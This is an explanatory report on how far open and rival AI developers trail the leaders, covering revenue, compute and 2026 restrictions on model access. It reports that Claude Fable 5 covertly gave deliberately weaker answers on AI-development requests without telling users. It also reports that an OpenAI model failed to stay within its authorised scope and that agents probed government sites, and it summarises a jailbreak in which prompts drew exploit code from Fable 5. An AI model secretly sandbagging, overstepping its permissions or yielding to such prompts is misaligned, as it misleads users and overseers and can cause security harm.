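An extra month is weak evidence of a trend. The index has grown by about 15 points a year, so a gap of 8 points should equal more than six months, not four. The two figures evidently summarise the gap differently, and the choice of method can shift the estimate by more than the extra month.

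A simple way to measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones is to find when a closed model first matched its score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis index and finds that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The same method applied to Epoch's scores gives a lag of seven months, because Gemini 3 Pro passed GLM-5.2's score in November 2025.

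The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap on these tests had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it narrowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of its index. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

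Some errors affect all these measurements. *How far behind are open models?* points out that luck has often slightly raised the score of the first model to pass a given threshold. Testers usually run more closed models, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score and may exaggerate the lag. It is also unclear which date to assign to a lag. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, and that lag could describe the market when o1-preview came out or when R1 did. A lag is known only once the follower has caught up, so the data won't yet show that a leader has recently pulled away.

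The measured gap between models also depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced its index in October 2026, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. The new version relies mainly on tests with private questions or answers. Open models may have done better on the old tests because their developers had trained for them, or the new tasks may simply be harder. Either way, the jump isn't evidence that open models suddenly fell behind.

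The newsletter Interconnects says the ECI gap has stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1, but calls the ECI incomplete. The index's coding tests use a simple loop and a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work inside more capable coding tools. A model may therefore be more or less useful in research than its ECI score suggests.

### Models that nobody outside can test

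Public rankings include a model only once outsiders can test it, so a leader that uses a model internally before releasing it is further ahead than the rankings show. In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers were already working with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier trend. Epoch's table lists an early version of this model without a score. OpenAI held the public record that spring, but Anthropic may have had the better model internally.

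If a leader uses a new model for two months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own immediately, a four-month lag between public releases means a six-month lag in the tools available for research. Followers may also delay their releases, so the error in the public figure depends on the difference between the two delays. Nobody publishes enough dates to calculate it.

### Revenue and prices

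Sales are much more concentrated than capability. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That difference is much larger than a capability lag of several months would suggest. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If that is right, customers could switch many tasks to cheaper models, but the revenue figures suggest most hadn't.

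The leaders' relative positions are less settled. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) gives OpenAI's annualised revenue as $5 billion at the start of 2025 and $13 billion in August. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $5 billion by July, which took it from a fifth of OpenAI's revenue to nearly two-fifths. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was five times what OpenAI's had been a year earlier. A challenger with a small market share could therefore still grow faster than the leader.

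Prices also suggest competition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, less than it charged for Fable 5.1. The cut was 20%, and OpenAI's list prices are also 20% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra than they were for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon is cheaper still, at $2 for input and $10 for output.

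Prices per token can mislead, because some models use many more tokens to do the same work. On the Artificial Analysis index's tests, Gemini 4 Carbon cost $7.76 a task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $12.99. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points less than Gemini 4 Carbon at about a sixth of the cost per task. A company with a model slightly below the best can therefore put a lot of pressure on prices. But falling prices don't rule out growing market power, because the cost of running a model of a given quality is also falling, and margins rise if costs fall faster than prices.

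### Who has the chips

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The large cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. This is the clearest sign of concentration in the data, but it reflects who owns the chips rather than who uses them.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. Google therefore supplies chips to a company whose models compete with its own.

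Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic had significantly fewer, but probably more than one million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch analysis, gives a best guess that these two and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million in operation worldwide. No frontier developer was close to controlling the supply. A well-funded newcomer could in principle have bought or rented plenty of compute, though its owners were using it for other purposes.

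Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That lag is surprisingly short given how few chips Chinese companies have, although distillation from American models may account for some of their progress.

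### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Anthropic's recent rise could be an effect of the research loop. In November 2025 its best public model was 3.8 ECI points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Over the next six and a half months Anthropic gained about 11 points while the frontier gained about 8, and by June it was level with OpenAI. During this period it also gave Claude a much larger share of its research and coding, and it had started with less compute than OpenAI.

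But other things also changed. Anthropic's revenue grew enormously, so it could rent more chips and hire more people. Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that it is a larger model and took more compute to train. Anthropic may also have chosen better research directions. An outsider who sees only the scores can't tell how much each of these contributed.

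The same problem affects the lag of open-weight models. The leading ones are mostly Chinese, so their lag reflects American export controls on chips, smaller revenue and a different pool of researchers as well as openness. Release dates may also reflect regulation and safety checks. For example, Google worked with the US government on testing before it began giving customers access to Gemini 4 Carbon. A longer wait would make Google look further behind without slowing its research.

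A company's lead can also cause its heavier use of AI, rather than result from it. The company with the best coding model has the most reason to automate its research, so leaders would use more AI than followers even if the AI didn't help them.

A more informative comparison would match companies that automated their research early with companies that had similar compute but automated later. Suppose one company gives AI agents most of its experiments in January and another does so in July. If automation helps, the first should pull ahead between January and July. After July, its lead in months should stop growing if the second company speeds up just as much. If the lead keeps growing while their compute is still similar, the early start has given the first company a lasting advantage.

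Researchers can't yet make this comparison well with public data. On the figures used earlier, if automation doubled the pace of algorithmic progress for six months, it would add only about 3.5 points to the ECI, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Growth in algorithmic efficiency inside each company would be a better measure, but developers don't publish it. And with only about five frontier developers, one lucky discovery could outweigh the effect of automation.

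The dates of adoption are unclear too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about once a month. If a rival's spending followed the same curve three months later, it would be an eighth as large as OpenAI's, but a survey that asked only whether each company used agents would count both as adopters. The rival could also be renting OpenAI's models, so its research would speed up partly because of OpenAI's progress. To make the comparison, researchers would need monthly figures for each developer's research compute and use of agents, including which models it uses.

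## Cases of restricted access, and proposed remedies

A follower can use the leader's model to speed up its own research only if the leader sells access and permits that use. In 2026 developers withheld some of their strongest models or limited what customers could do with them, and a US government order took two off the market for more than two weeks. Most of these restrictions had a stated safety reason. Some affected rivals' research, while others mainly affected who could sell finished products.

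### Models held back from release

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, partly because, the company said, the model was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It gave access first to a chosen group of users. On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for partners doing defensive security work in its Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the Glasswing partners, so they included companies that build competing models.

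Anthropic's researchers were working with Mythos Preview in March, at least ten weeks before the public could buy a model of that class. In the earlier illustration, a slightly shorter delay kept the follower two months behind. This suggests that Anthropic gained an advantage in building AI, even though the reason for the delay was cybersecurity. Nobody has measured how much faster the staff worked with Mythos Preview than with the models that rivals could rent, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

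OpenAI's restriction on GPT-6 Astra was narrower. In September 2026 the company rated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests but still writes ordinary code, including code for training models. The restriction gives the chosen testers an advantage in security work but has little effect on who can build AI.

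Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept it for further training. A developer can still use a model that is too risky to sell to help build its successor, while rivals can't rent it. But the Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI had also restricted its own work, pausing training of its latest models after its agents probed US government sites. Unlike a delayed release, which mainly reduces sales, a pause in training slows the developer's own research.

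### Limits on using Claude Fable 5 to build AI

Fable 5 came with a restriction on AI development work. Anthropic justified it in the original system card, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". If a request concerned work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These would presumably include organisations trying to build competing models.

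AI researchers objected within hours, mostly to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised and decided to make the limits visible. Flagged requests now go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that Anthropic kept the restriction.

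Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the policy let the leading laboratory use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that this would advance the frontier and widen the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that talk of AI safety is a cover for monopolistic behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, however, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors build frontier models, even if its motive is partly commercial.

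This is the clearest case of an advantage in building AI, because Anthropic restricted work that feeds the research loop but remained free to do that work itself. The practical effect was probably modest at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was level with Fable 5 on Epoch AI's scores in June, so a developer that Anthropic turned away could look for similar help elsewhere. If every leading company adopted such limits, small developers and universities would have to rely on weaker open-weight models. OpenAI and Google would lose much less, since they have strong models of their own.

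### Terms of use and distillation

Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Such terms are hard to enforce, because a request that produces training data can look like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis. Such a prompt is harmless by itself but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

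In that post, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and alleges that the developers got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

| Accused developer | Exchanges | Share of the total | What the requests targeted |
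|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 21% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounts for only about 1% of the alleged exchanges. MiniMax's total is about 16 times the 800,000 samples used to train the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, although each exchange with Claude may not have become a training example. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

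These figures come from Anthropic, which attributed the accounts using internet addresses, payment patterns and other data that outsiders can't inspect. Its post includes no reply from the three companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. OpenAI's account adds some support, but both accusers compete with DeepSeek.

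Anthropic argues that a model trained this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, and that releasing it openly would spread the danger. It also says that recent progress by the Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on American models, but doesn't estimate how much. If the accusations are true, access to a leading model helps with building AI, since Claude supplied both examples and grades, and a ban doesn't fully prevent followers from getting that help.

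### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November and provide no new ones before then. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms, noting that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. It also said that advancing capabilities made it more responsible for how customers used the forthcoming Astra.

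The planned cutoff would have helped OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the cutoff as using model access to compete. But OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to its chief executive. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* adds that customers could still have reached the models through their own OpenAI accounts or a cloud provider.

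OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day it was due to end and announced a new agreement on 2 December. The agreement gives Cursor, now called Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement also strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic.

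The dispute was mainly about selling AI, but it also had some bearing on building it. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's AI unit was training a model jointly with Cursor, and outputs passing through the tool could be useful training data. The reversal suggests that a leader may have commercial reasons to supply even a rival it distrusts.

### The US order on foreign access

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

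The government was concerned that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same, with Claude Haiku 4.5 among those able to write the exploit code. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

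On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. For a few days, then, certain American organisations could use the strongest model but no foreign ones could.

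Unlike the restrictions in the other cases, the order also applied inside the developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that it covered the company's own foreign employees, so it restricted some of Anthropic's work on AI as well as its sales. It also gave competitors a brief opportunity to win customers. The order ended too soon to show what a long ban would do. A lasting ban could give American developers a research advantage over foreign ones, but they would also lose foreign customers and the full use of their foreign staff.

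### Contestability and merger policy

In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) proposes that the US government encourage competition among suppliers of computing power, make it easier for smaller companies to build models and applications, and keep the channels for selling AI products open. He favours acting before the market's structure becomes difficult to change.

His main precedent is a 1956 settlement that required AT&T, the telephone monopoly, to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists found that later innovation building on these patents rose by 15% outside telecommunications, and that small and medium-sized companies were responsible for a significant share of it. The settlement also revealed that AT&T had kept inventions such as the answering machine off the market because it feared they would harm its own business.

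The precedent fits AI imperfectly. A patent already describes an invention publicly, so competitors needed only permission to use it. AI developers keep their best training methods secret, so a similar settlement would have to make them reveal those methods. That could weaken the incentive to look for new ones. Corrigan himself cites research in which competition increases innovation up to a point, then reduces it because rivals copy advances quickly and profits become too small to pay for research. AT&T's monopoly profits also helped fund the laboratory that made the inventions.

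Merger policy has a similar difficulty. SpaceX bought Cursor to get a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, so blocking the purchase might have protected the leaders. Regulators could instead have required Cursor to keep offering rival models, but that wouldn't have prevented this dispute, because SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models and OpenAI threatened to withdraw them. Only requiring OpenAI to supply its competitors would have prevented it, and that would make it harder for OpenAI to refuse customers for genuine safety reasons.

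In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, according to Reuters. Axios described the subject as AI safety, so the inquiry may not cover access to models.

### Shared data, public compute and open weights

If large developers learn more because they have more users, regulators could make them share some of their user data. Corrigan identifies access to data as one of four points at which incumbents can hold back competitors. If user data has diminishing returns, a small developer could gain a lot while the leader lost little. The strongest objection is privacy, since conversations contain business secrets and personal details that are hard to remove reliably. Sharing the model's answers would also amount to compulsory distillation. Sharing reports of how a model failed, without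 the conversations, would avoid much of both problems, but the reports would be less useful for training.

Public computing power would help researchers who can't afford their own. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes a research commons that would combine public and philanthropic money with frontier-scale compute, staff and access to the best models. He argues that broad participation also improves safety, because more people can find and correct mistakes.

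Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies, and hopes that scarcity will lead its researchers to ideas those companies overlook. If costs fall as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, the commons would need roughly $500 million to match a $2 billion model a year later. A model like that could support valuable independent research, but it wouldn't remove the leaders' head start. Chips also don't replace access to the leaders' models, so a university with plenty of compute would still run into Fable 5's limits on AI development.

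Open-weight release solves the access problem more completely, since nobody can switch off a model that others have downloaded. This also makes it the remedy with the most serious safety objection. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 within weeks of learning about a weakness, but the developer of an open-weight model can't update every copy, and users can train the safeguards away. The Amazon case shows that restricting a model achieves little when weaker models can already do the same thing. But when only the strongest model has an ability, restricting it gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities.

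A rule could require developers to publish their models' weights after a delay. After a year, though, the published models would probably be weaker than the open-weight models already available, which have recently trailed the frontier by about three to seven months. A delay short enough to help competitors would leave less time for safety work.

### Reporting, outside evaluation and slowdowns

Developers could report when they start using each new model internally, what they use it for and when outsiders get access. This would show how long their private advantage lasts. The main objection is that rivals would learn about research plans from the dates and uses, but developers could report them to a government agency in confidence, as with automation figures. Reporting alone wouldn't shorten the delay before outsiders get access, but it would help regulators decide whether the delay needs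 a remedy.

Giving evaluators early access addresses safety more directly. After the June order, Anthropic promised to let US government partners test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and the safeguards on those models, before broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for the testing. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that includes outside auditors. Evaluators get access to look for dangers, so neither arrangement gives a rival the right to use a leading model in its own research.

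Early testing could even lengthen a leader's head start. If evaluation takes a month and the developer keeps using the model internally, customers and competitors wait a month longer while the developer's research continues. Testing before internal use would avoid this, but would slow the research and might be impractical for models that change every few days. Government evaluators also need limits on their power. The Defense Department had earlier designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants that power to follow a transparent process set out in law.

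Safety rules can favour incumbents because compliance has a fixed cost. If testing costs $20 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion project and 40% to that of a $50 million one. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability or spending would spare small developers, though companies just above the threshold would still pay a larger share of their budgets than the leaders. Exempting every company behind the leaders would be hard to justify if their models were dangerous too.

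A coordinated slowdown could protect the leaders or help their rivals, depending on its terms. In the earlier example, one developer is four months behind the other. If both stop all research for six months, the follower is still four months behind when they resume. If they agree not to go beyond the leader's present capability, the follower can use the first four months to catch up. If they delay only public releases, the leader can keep improving its internal models while customers and regulators see no change.

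Verification is the hardest part of an international slowdown. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) discusses Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown that developers in several countries could verify. The company acknowledges that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Goldstein thinks China is unlikely to join because it wants to close the American lead in computing power. Without China, a pause would reduce American incumbents' advantage over Chinese rivals but might preserve their advantage over American newcomers.
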